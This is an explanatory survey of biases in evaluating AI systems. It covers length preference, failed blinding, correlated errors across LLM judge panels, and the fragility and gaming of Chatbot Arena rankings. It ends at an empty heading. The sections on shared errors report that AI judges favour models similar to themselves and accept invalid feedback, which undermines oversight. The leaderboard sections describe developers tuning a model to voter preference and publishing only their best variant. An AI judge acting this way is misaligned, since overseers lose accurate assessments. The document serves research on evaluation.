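Pooling studies does not remove a bias towards longer answers if most of the studies share it. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them. The pooled ratings favoured AI by 1.02 standard deviations (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). None of the ten studies was a randomised controlled trial, and the AI's answers were generally longer.

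Newer models have also done well in this kind of comparison. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. The Reddit replies received significantly more negative ratings on nine of ten criteria, all except references to sources. Volunteers' Reddit replies are still an easy standard to beat, though current models probably are better than GPT-3.5 at answering such questions.

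### When raters can tell who wrote the answer

Ayers and colleagues removed names and phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from the answers. This formally blinded the raters, but blinding only works if they can't recognise the author from the text.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used a similar procedure and then checked whether the blinding had worked. They took 70 questions about medicines that staff, mostly at one German hospital, had sent to its drug information centre in 2023. Three doctors, who also co-wrote the paper, compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT's, without names and in random order. They identified the AI's answers 98.6%, 100% and 100% of the time, and preferred the human answers in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of cases. Krichevsky and colleagues write that the blinding had failed in practice and that confirmation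 bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, may have affected the ratings.

The raters agreed almost perfectly about which answers were better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). We would expect such high agreement if the human answers were clearly better, but also if the three raters, who were colleagues, recognised ChatGPT's style and expected it to do badly. They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors, with an alpha of 0.49.

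There is good evidence that the human answers were better. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. The raters found factual errors in 33% to 56% of its answers and in 6% to 17% of the human ones. Raters who correctly guessed the source had an opportunity to be biased, but mistakes like these make it hard to tell whether they were. A doctor who reads that insulin is a painkiller will mark the answer down and guess that a chatbot wrote it, so the correct guess may result from the answer's low quality rather than cause its low rating.

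Raters who recognise an AI's answers do not always mark them down. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior UK diabetes specialists and a system built on GPT-5.1 answer the same 144 questions from patients about glucose readings. The specialists then rated the system's answers and one another's, with names removed, and guessed who had written each. Their definite guesses were right 87.5% of the time, yet they gave the AI an average of 4.37 out of 5 and their colleagues 3.58.

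Guo and colleagues suggested that the specialists write 150 to 250 words, but the specialists' answers averaged 73 words and the AI's averaged 211. In a statistical model that included word count, length was not significantly linked to overall quality, and longer answers from specialists received lower ratings for empathy. This is better evidence against the length explanation than a simple comparison of averages. It is still limited, because only six specialists wrote the human answers, their average lengths ranged from 40 to 191 words, and those who wrote more may also have differed from the others in other ways.

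| Study | Length of AI answers | Length of human answers | Whose answers raters favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | 211 words | 52 words | AI |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,471 characters | 254 characters | AI |
| Schulz and colleagues | about 290 words | about 55 words | AI |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 186 words (median) | 77 words (median) | Human |
| Guo and colleagues | 211 words | 73 words | AI |

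Length did not always decide the result, since the AI's answers were at least twice as long in every study and Krichevsky's raters still did not favour ChatGPT. An evaluator who finds a possible bias can't assume which system it helps. A preference for long answers would usually favour the AI, while a preference for human authors would count against it if raters saw a label or recognised the style. Both biases can operate in one study and partly cancel, so a result that looks unbiased may combine two large biases.

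### Checking answers from a model that is usually right

In some evaluations, people check whether a model's answer is correct instead of choosing between two. They may be too generous because they expect the model to be right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 106 freelancers for an experiment with 48 difficult questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated which was correct, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was actually correct 75% of the time. They updated their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and then updated them again.

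The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Participants ended up choosing the correct answer 73% to 74% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims, even one that did not settle the question. That is plausible, since a wrong answer can contain many true statements. But the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones where online information was misleading. To separate these explanations, researchers could show different people opposite AI answers to the same question and see whether the same search results pushed them in opposite directions. Ten people who researched the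 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were correct 73% of the time, so seeing the answers neither helped nor hurt much overall.

Undeserved trust becomes a differential bias if raters trust one system more than another. If Florence's raters know system A by reputation but have never heard of B, they may catch fewer of A's wrong answers. This would favour A, just as a judge with lower specificity for A would.

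In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues tried to counter the bias by showing half of the participants arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. These participants were more accurate than the others on questions where the model's original answer was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Across all questions, the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants who saw them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone.

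## Measurements of shared errors among judges and raters

The case for using a panel of judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as a group grows, if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their mistakes independently. If independent judges are each right 68% of the time on a choice between two options, a majority of three will be right 76% of the time and a majority of nine 87%. Voting improves accuracy much less when judges make the same mistakes.

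### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli measured the difference using three sets of questions about language. Two sets ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third asks which of two explanations fits a situation better. In earlier research, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The nine judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models. Kohli also ran them on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two AI answers.

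| Questions (1,000 in each set) | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three labels) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (three labels) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (two labels) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (two answers) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

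The effective votes come from the panel formula given earlier. On MNLI, individual judges were wrong about 28% to 36% of the time. At those rates, nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but these nine were all wrong on 51. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

The last column comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them, then measured how often each judge gave each label in each group, depending on which label was correct. The simulation used those rates to draw nine independent votes on every item, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated judges were therefore as accurate as the real ones in each group, but one judge's mistake on an item did not make another's more likely. Their majority was right 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 percentage points more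 than the real panel's.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of this gap. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised MNLI accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four sets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. Weights based on the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. At least one judge had the right answer on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but the votes did not show which judges were right.

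Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The average error correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the two judges with the highest correlation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

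### Shared mistakes or ambiguous questions?

These figures arguably overstate shared errors where people are closely divided. If 51 out of 100 people choose one label and 49 choose another, a judge that agrees with the 49 is hardly making a mistake, but when nine judges do so, Kohli's method counts nine shared errors.

Kohli tested in several ways whether contentious items explained the correlation between judges' errors. The simulation already allowed for how much people disagreed, which explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI. Sorting the items more finely, into ten groups, raised the share to between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items that people had found about equally contentious. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, although it should have persisted if contentious items fully explained it. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80%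 of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

These checks rule out human disagreement as the main cause of the correlation. They don't show that the judges share a flaw in reasoning, because two items that divide people equally can still differ greatly in how hard they are for AI models. Ambiguity does account for some of the items that all nine judges got wrong. Of these 51 items, 36 were in the most contentious third, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the people.

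*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, which avoids the problem of treating one label as correct. It then calculates how many randomly chosen people would match the full group of 100 people as closely as the judges do. On samples from the same three datasets, the answer for 32 judges was 2.3 to 3.8 people. A second measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. Kohli's method gave about two for the same panels, so it makes judges look somewhat more alike than they are, but even the highest figure is far below 32. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would raise the first measure by about 0.1.

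Too few human labels can also exaggerate shared error. If the reference label for an item is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. When the researchers based the reference on five human labels per item instead of 100, the second measure fell to between 3.4 and 4.4, although the judges' answers had not changed. Many evaluations have even fewer human labels per item.

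Reference answers can be wrong in ordinary tests too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark that all 37 models it examined answered incorrectly. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others. At least some of that agreement came from flaws in the test.

### Are people more independent?

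Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these datasets, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. Inverting the formula gives an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 for the human raters, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges. The difference in panel size matters little, since nine human raters with those correlations would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 votes.

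But the comparison favours people. Kohli had no panel of ten people who had all labelled the same items, so the estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for each item, scored against the majority of the same 100 people. If 70 people make the same mistake, their answer counts as correct and the 30 who were right count as wrong. The human figure therefore can't include mistakes that most people share, although the judges' figure does include those that most judges share.

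The estimate still shows how much correlation arises when people find some items more ambiguous than others, and the correlation among the judges is considerably higher. But it isn't evidence that ten raters whom Florence hires and trains together would give her four or more independent opinions about two AI systems.

### A panel that beat all its members

The best single judge did about as well as Kohli's panel on MNLI and better on the other three sets. An Amazon study, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It used 21 AI judges, made up of seven models with three different prompts each, to check 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. Each judge read a listing and a claim about the product, such as that its colour was silver, and decided whether the listing supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

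The 21 judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

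Part of the panel's lead may come from how the researchers established the correct labels. The program that wrote each listing also supplied a label, and the researchers accepted it without further checks if the panel's majority agreed, as happened for 88.9% of the labels. An expert examined 400 of these and disagreed with 12. After weighting, this implies that about 2% of all the labels in the dataset are wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge would match the panel only if it had been right on about three-quarters of those items, so the panel probably did beat it, but perhaps by one or two points instead of three.

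The two studies are compatible because the number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap on average, which does not determine whether a panel beats its best member. In both studies the panel did better than its *average* member, by 4.5 points on MNLI and 7.2 points at Amazon. To beat its best judge as well, a panel must correct that judge's mistakes more often than it overrules the judge's right answers. Amazon's panel did this. Its judges were right 88% of the time on average, against 68% for Kohli's on MNLI, so fewer items had a majority of mistaken judges.

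Amazon's result may be the less typical one. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every combination of three models from pools of 20 to 30 models on three question-answering benchmarks. A majority vote beat the best of the three models in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations on the respective benchmarks, although in every combination another model correctly answered at least one question that the best one missed. These models answered questions rather than graded other systems, but the arithmetic of voting is the same.

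But an evaluator without trusted labels doesn't know which judge is best. Amazon's single judges ranged from 76% to 92% accurate, and a panel at least protects against picking the worst one. With some labels, the evaluator can also choose a better panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their diversity by 25% to 56%. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and replaced strong judges that largely duplicated one another.

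### How widely models share mistakes

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined models answering multiple-choice questions. It compared pairs of models from two public leaderboards on questions that both had answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

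Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. Comparing models with each other is more informative. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors, but so did accurate models with neither in common. If that trend continues, replacing old judges with better ones will reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to correct by majority vote.

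Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem in newer judges. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict but write no text. Despite this difference, the judges often made the same mistakes. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

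Human labels are most likely to be mistaken where a judge's "errors" are most confident, so those figures may overstate the problem. On all seven sets of answers rated on a scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For replies in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot answers, the average weighted kappa between Jev and the three LLM judges was 0.66, compared with 0.31 between these judges and people. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three LLM judges also gave lower ratings than people did. Some of the shared error is therefore general harshness, which largely cancels out when an evaluator compares two systems.

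### When most judges make the same mistake

Condorcet's theorem also implies that if each judge is wrong more often than right on some kind of item, a majority vote will be less accurate on those items than a single judge.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, found that AI judges shared a tendency to accept invalid feedback. AI models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but rejected less than 25% of the feedback that the experts considered invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted nearly everything still appeared accurate.

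A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If 14 independent judges each caught a quarter of the invalid items, a majority vote would reject even less, under 4%. Rejecting an item when at least four judges rejected it worked better, catching 30.9% of the invalid feedback while still passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. With independent errors, the same rule would have caught about 48% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

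This leniency makes real differences between systems look smaller, even if it favours no system. A judge that passes 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones has a Youden's *J* of 0.21, so a true gap of five points between two systems would appear as about one point.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, examined whether a lack of information might cause shared blind spots. They altered a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models whether each statement was correct. The models' misses correlated at 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three models accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as independent judges would have when a number was altered, and 18 times as often when a name was altered. When the models could read a trusted source alongside each statement, the researchers saw no case in which all three accepted a false one.

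This was a best case because the sources contained what the judges needed to know. When the researchers found sources with an ordinary search method instead, the judges still accepted fewer false statements but also rejected more true ones. A question of taste, such as which of two poems is better, may have no source to look up.

### What shared errors do to a comparison

These correlations do not show which system, if either, the shared mistakes favour, and Florence would get a false result only if they favoured one. This could happen, for example, if the judge shared more of system A's mistakes and so passed more of A's wrong answers. The judge's specificity would then differ between the systems, as it did in the earlier example, where the difference created a false six-point gap.

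Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether nine judges favored models similar to themselves. Each model answered the same questions in two formats. Its multiple-choice answers gave its true accuracy, and the judges marked its free-form answers without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity by how often a model and a judge gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

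In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of free-response answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%. Unless the models' order reverses when they answer in their own words, the judge ranked them incorrectly. Many evaluators exclude the judge's own model from comparisons to avoid self-preference, but doing so would not have prevented this.

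Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Both errors narrow the measured gap between weak and strong systems. The overrating was often greatest for models from the judge's own company.

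Adding judges with the same preference makes a false result look more certain. Suppose that Florence's judge favours A by 0.45 points and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, which gave her an 11% chance of a false positive with 100 questions in the earlier calculation. If she averages nine judges with the same bias and independent random errors, the standard deviation of the random error falls to 1.5 points but the bias stays at 0.45, so her chance of a false positive rises to 41%. If the judges' random errors have a correlation of 0.39, it rises to only about 17%, because averaging removes less of the random error that obscures the bias.

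A majority vote can amplify a bias that judges share. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each of nine judges independently picks A 55% of the time because it likes A's style. Each judge has a bias of five percentage points, but the majority will pick A 62% of the time, a bias of 12 points. With 100 comparisons, the chance of a false positive is about 17% with one judge and 68% with the panel. Correlated votes would reduce this amplification, and if the judges always voted the same way, the panel would have the same five-point bias as each member.

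### Raters who use AI themselves

Human ratings can reveal a preference that all the AI judges share, as long as the human raters don't share it too. However, some crowdworkers now use AI for part of their work.

How many crowd workers use AI depends heavily on the site. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' typing and pasting. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They inferred this from behaviour such as pasting in text and could not confirm it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions.

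Both figures are about writing. Raters may have less reason to use AI when they only have to click a score, but comparing two long technical answers is hard work, and a rater can paste both into a chatbot in seconds. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a labelling task. With copying and pasting disabled, 165 American crowd workers agreed with other human annotators less than AI models did. If most of the workers had been submitting a chatbot's labels, they should have agreed with those annotators about as well as the models did. The workers also disagreed most about the texts that divided the AI models, so human and AI errors probably overlap somewhat even when no rater uses AI.

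Simple measures to keep participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made answers worse.

Even a minority of such raters could distort a check on a judge. Suppose Florence's judge favours A by 0.5 points, and she hires people to test it for bias. If 30% of them copy their scores from the same model, and the rest are unbiased, the human ratings will favour A by 0.15 points. The judge's bias will then appear to be 0.35 points instead of 0.5. The 0.15-point bias is also well above the earlier threshold of 0.09 points for 1,000 questions, so the human ratings could mislead her too.

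## Evidence from public leaderboards

Some of the largest collections of human ratings come from public leaderboards, where anyone can vote on which of two AI systems gave the better answer. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

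*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't favour a name unless they get a model to reveal it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators discard conversations in which someone tries this, and these account for less than 4% of votes.

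By October 2026, Arena had separate leaderboards for text, code, images, video, web search and documents. Its leaderboard for agents that carry out tasks also measures behaviour, such as how often a model's commands fail. An AI judge now decides what counts as a failed command, so its biases can affect that leaderboard too.

### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model one rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

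*chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))*

If A is rated 1,400 and B is rated 1,300, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of their comparisons. With a 50-point lead, A should win 57% of the time, and with a 10-point lead, only 51.4%.

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The ratings of two models can be compared even if no vote pitted them against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

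When two models are almost evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. The standard error of a win rate from *n* votes is 50/√*n* percentage points, so a model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points if its opponents are similar in strength and their ratings are well measured. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way.

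### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard's winner. The paper's program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

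Removing a few votes can reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied. If A beats B in 501 of 1,000 votes, removing three of A's wins puts it behind, 498 to 499. If A had won 550, it would take 101 removals.

Surprising results also have more influence on Bradley–Terry ratings. A vote affects a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A model rated 400 points above its opponent is predicted to win 91% of the time, so a loss lowers its rating ten times as much as a win raises it. The two votes that Huang and colleagues removed were both losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b.

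The leader was harder to displace when its close rivals were excluded. After the researchers excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63, or about 0.1% of the original votes.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. With *n* votes between two systems, a lead becomes significant at about 1.96√*n* votes, and removing slightly more than that many of the leader's wins reverses it. For a barely significant lead, that is about 6% of the votes when *n* is 1,000, 2% when *n* is 10,000 and 0.2% when *n* is a million.

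These calculations assume that someone picks the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the same model stayed first in 77% of trials. Arena also publishes rankings that let models tie when their confidence intervals overlap. Changing which models shared first place in such a ranking required removing 29 votes.

MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert raters and carefully written questions, was much less fragile, and its leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and the questions explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, so it may simply have had fewer close rivals. In professional basketball, where scores rather than votes decide the winner, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top-rated team.

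Fragility is therefore different from bias. If two models are equally good, a few votes will decide which one finishes slightly ahead. A biased ranking, however, can be very stable. Suppose raters' preference for long answers gives model A 55% of 10,000 votes against an equally good rival. Someone would have to remove 1,001 of A's wins to reverse the result, so the test would classify this false finding as robust.

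### What style is worth in rating points

Researchers can estimate the effect of such preferences by adding them to the rating formula. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) did this for people's votes from Chatbot Arena and an AI judge's verdicts from the WildBench benchmark. For each feature, the table shows how much a typical difference between two answers changed a model's rating. For scale, 50 points separated the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena at the time. The models and the judge are now old.

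| Feature of the answer | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 41 | 48 |
| In the favoured position | 3 | 38 |
| Easier to read | 11 | −4 |
| More positive in tone | 8 | 0 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |

Varying the order cancels the judge's 38-point position effect but not the effect of length, because some models consistently write more than others. The two columns come from different sets of questions, so they allow only a rough comparison between people and AI judges.

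The leaderboard's operators introduced their own adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes adding the length of the answers and their use of lists, headers and bold text to the Bradley–Terry formula:

*log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + 0.249 × difference in length + smaller terms for formatting*

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The formula divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500, and then rescales the result. If one unit on the new scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is longer by one unit beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, which is worth about 43 rating points. The coefficients for formatting were only 0.019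 to 0.031.

The adjustment changed many models' places on the overall leaderboard:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

### What votes alone cannot separate

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because a coefficient can include the effect of something missing from the formula. When LMSYS adjusted for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. LMSYS acknowledges that the length coefficient may likewise include the effect of better content, for example when step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

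Votes can be used to measure the effect of position fairly well if the site assigns positions at random. The effect of length is harder to measure because answer length depends on the model. Comparing a model's long answers with its own short ones doesn't solve the problem, because the longer answers may also contain more relevant content. Researchers would have to vary length themselves, as in the controlled experiments on judges. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

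Adjusting for tone raises the same difficulty. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the adjustment to tone and emoji. Very positive answers had won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones, and very negative answers had won 54%. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues think very negative answers beat neutral ones because some people ask chatbots to insult them. An insulting answer to "Roast me" does what the user asked, so an adjustment for tone could take away credit that it deserves.

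The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect in web search, so its operators left the style adjustment off the search leaderboard while they studied the difference.

The raw ranking shows which models voters liked, while the adjusted ranking estimates which they would have liked if the answers had been equally long and similarly formatted, assuming the formula is right. Neither can be compared with a true ranking, because nobody knows which answers voters would have chosen if they had checked every claim or ignored style. Millions of votes can make both rankings very precise, but they don't establish which one better measures quality.

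### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also bias a leaderboard by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. They found that Meta was testing 27 models under false names in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google was testing ten. A company could test many variants, see their scores and release only the one that did best.

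Publishing only the best variant's score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score contains an independent random error. The best score falls below a given level only if all ten do. For that to happen half the time, each must have a 93.3% chance of falling below the level, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, that level is 1.5 standard errors above the true value, which makes it the median of the best score. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

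Combined with the formula for a rating's standard error, this gives the expected inflation in points:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A few rating points can matter near the top of a leaderboard. If a rival's rating is known exactly, an equally good variant has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. With ten such variants, the chance that at least one does is 22%.

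Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points. But because of this noise, a developer who always published the higher of two such scores would gain about six points on average.

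The two sides disagreed much more about the effect of testing many variants. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. These gains would require the variants' measured scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note responding to the simulation, objects that the chosen spread determines the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

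Another objection in the note is that the simulation combines luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best measured score will be about 18 points above the average variant's true rating, with about 13 of those points coming from a real advantage and five from luck.

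New votes gradually remove the luck from a score. If a variant's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to about six points, assuming the old votes still count. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score.

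New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from style, because if one of the ten variants has a higher rating for being chattier, new voters will probably like it for the same reason. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. The experimental version was one of the models that fell after Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

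Both sides had a stake in this dispute. Several of Singh's coauthors worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. They also disagreed about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately.

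### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Developers whose models appear more often see more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 30%. The questions are useful for training because some are asked again. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

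To test whether training on Arena data gives a model an advantage, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard. The version whose training material was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). Arena objected that an AI judge, not people, chose the winners on ArenaHard. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can help a model on similar questions, but it doesn't show how many points the model would gain from human voters.

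### Choices made by the operators

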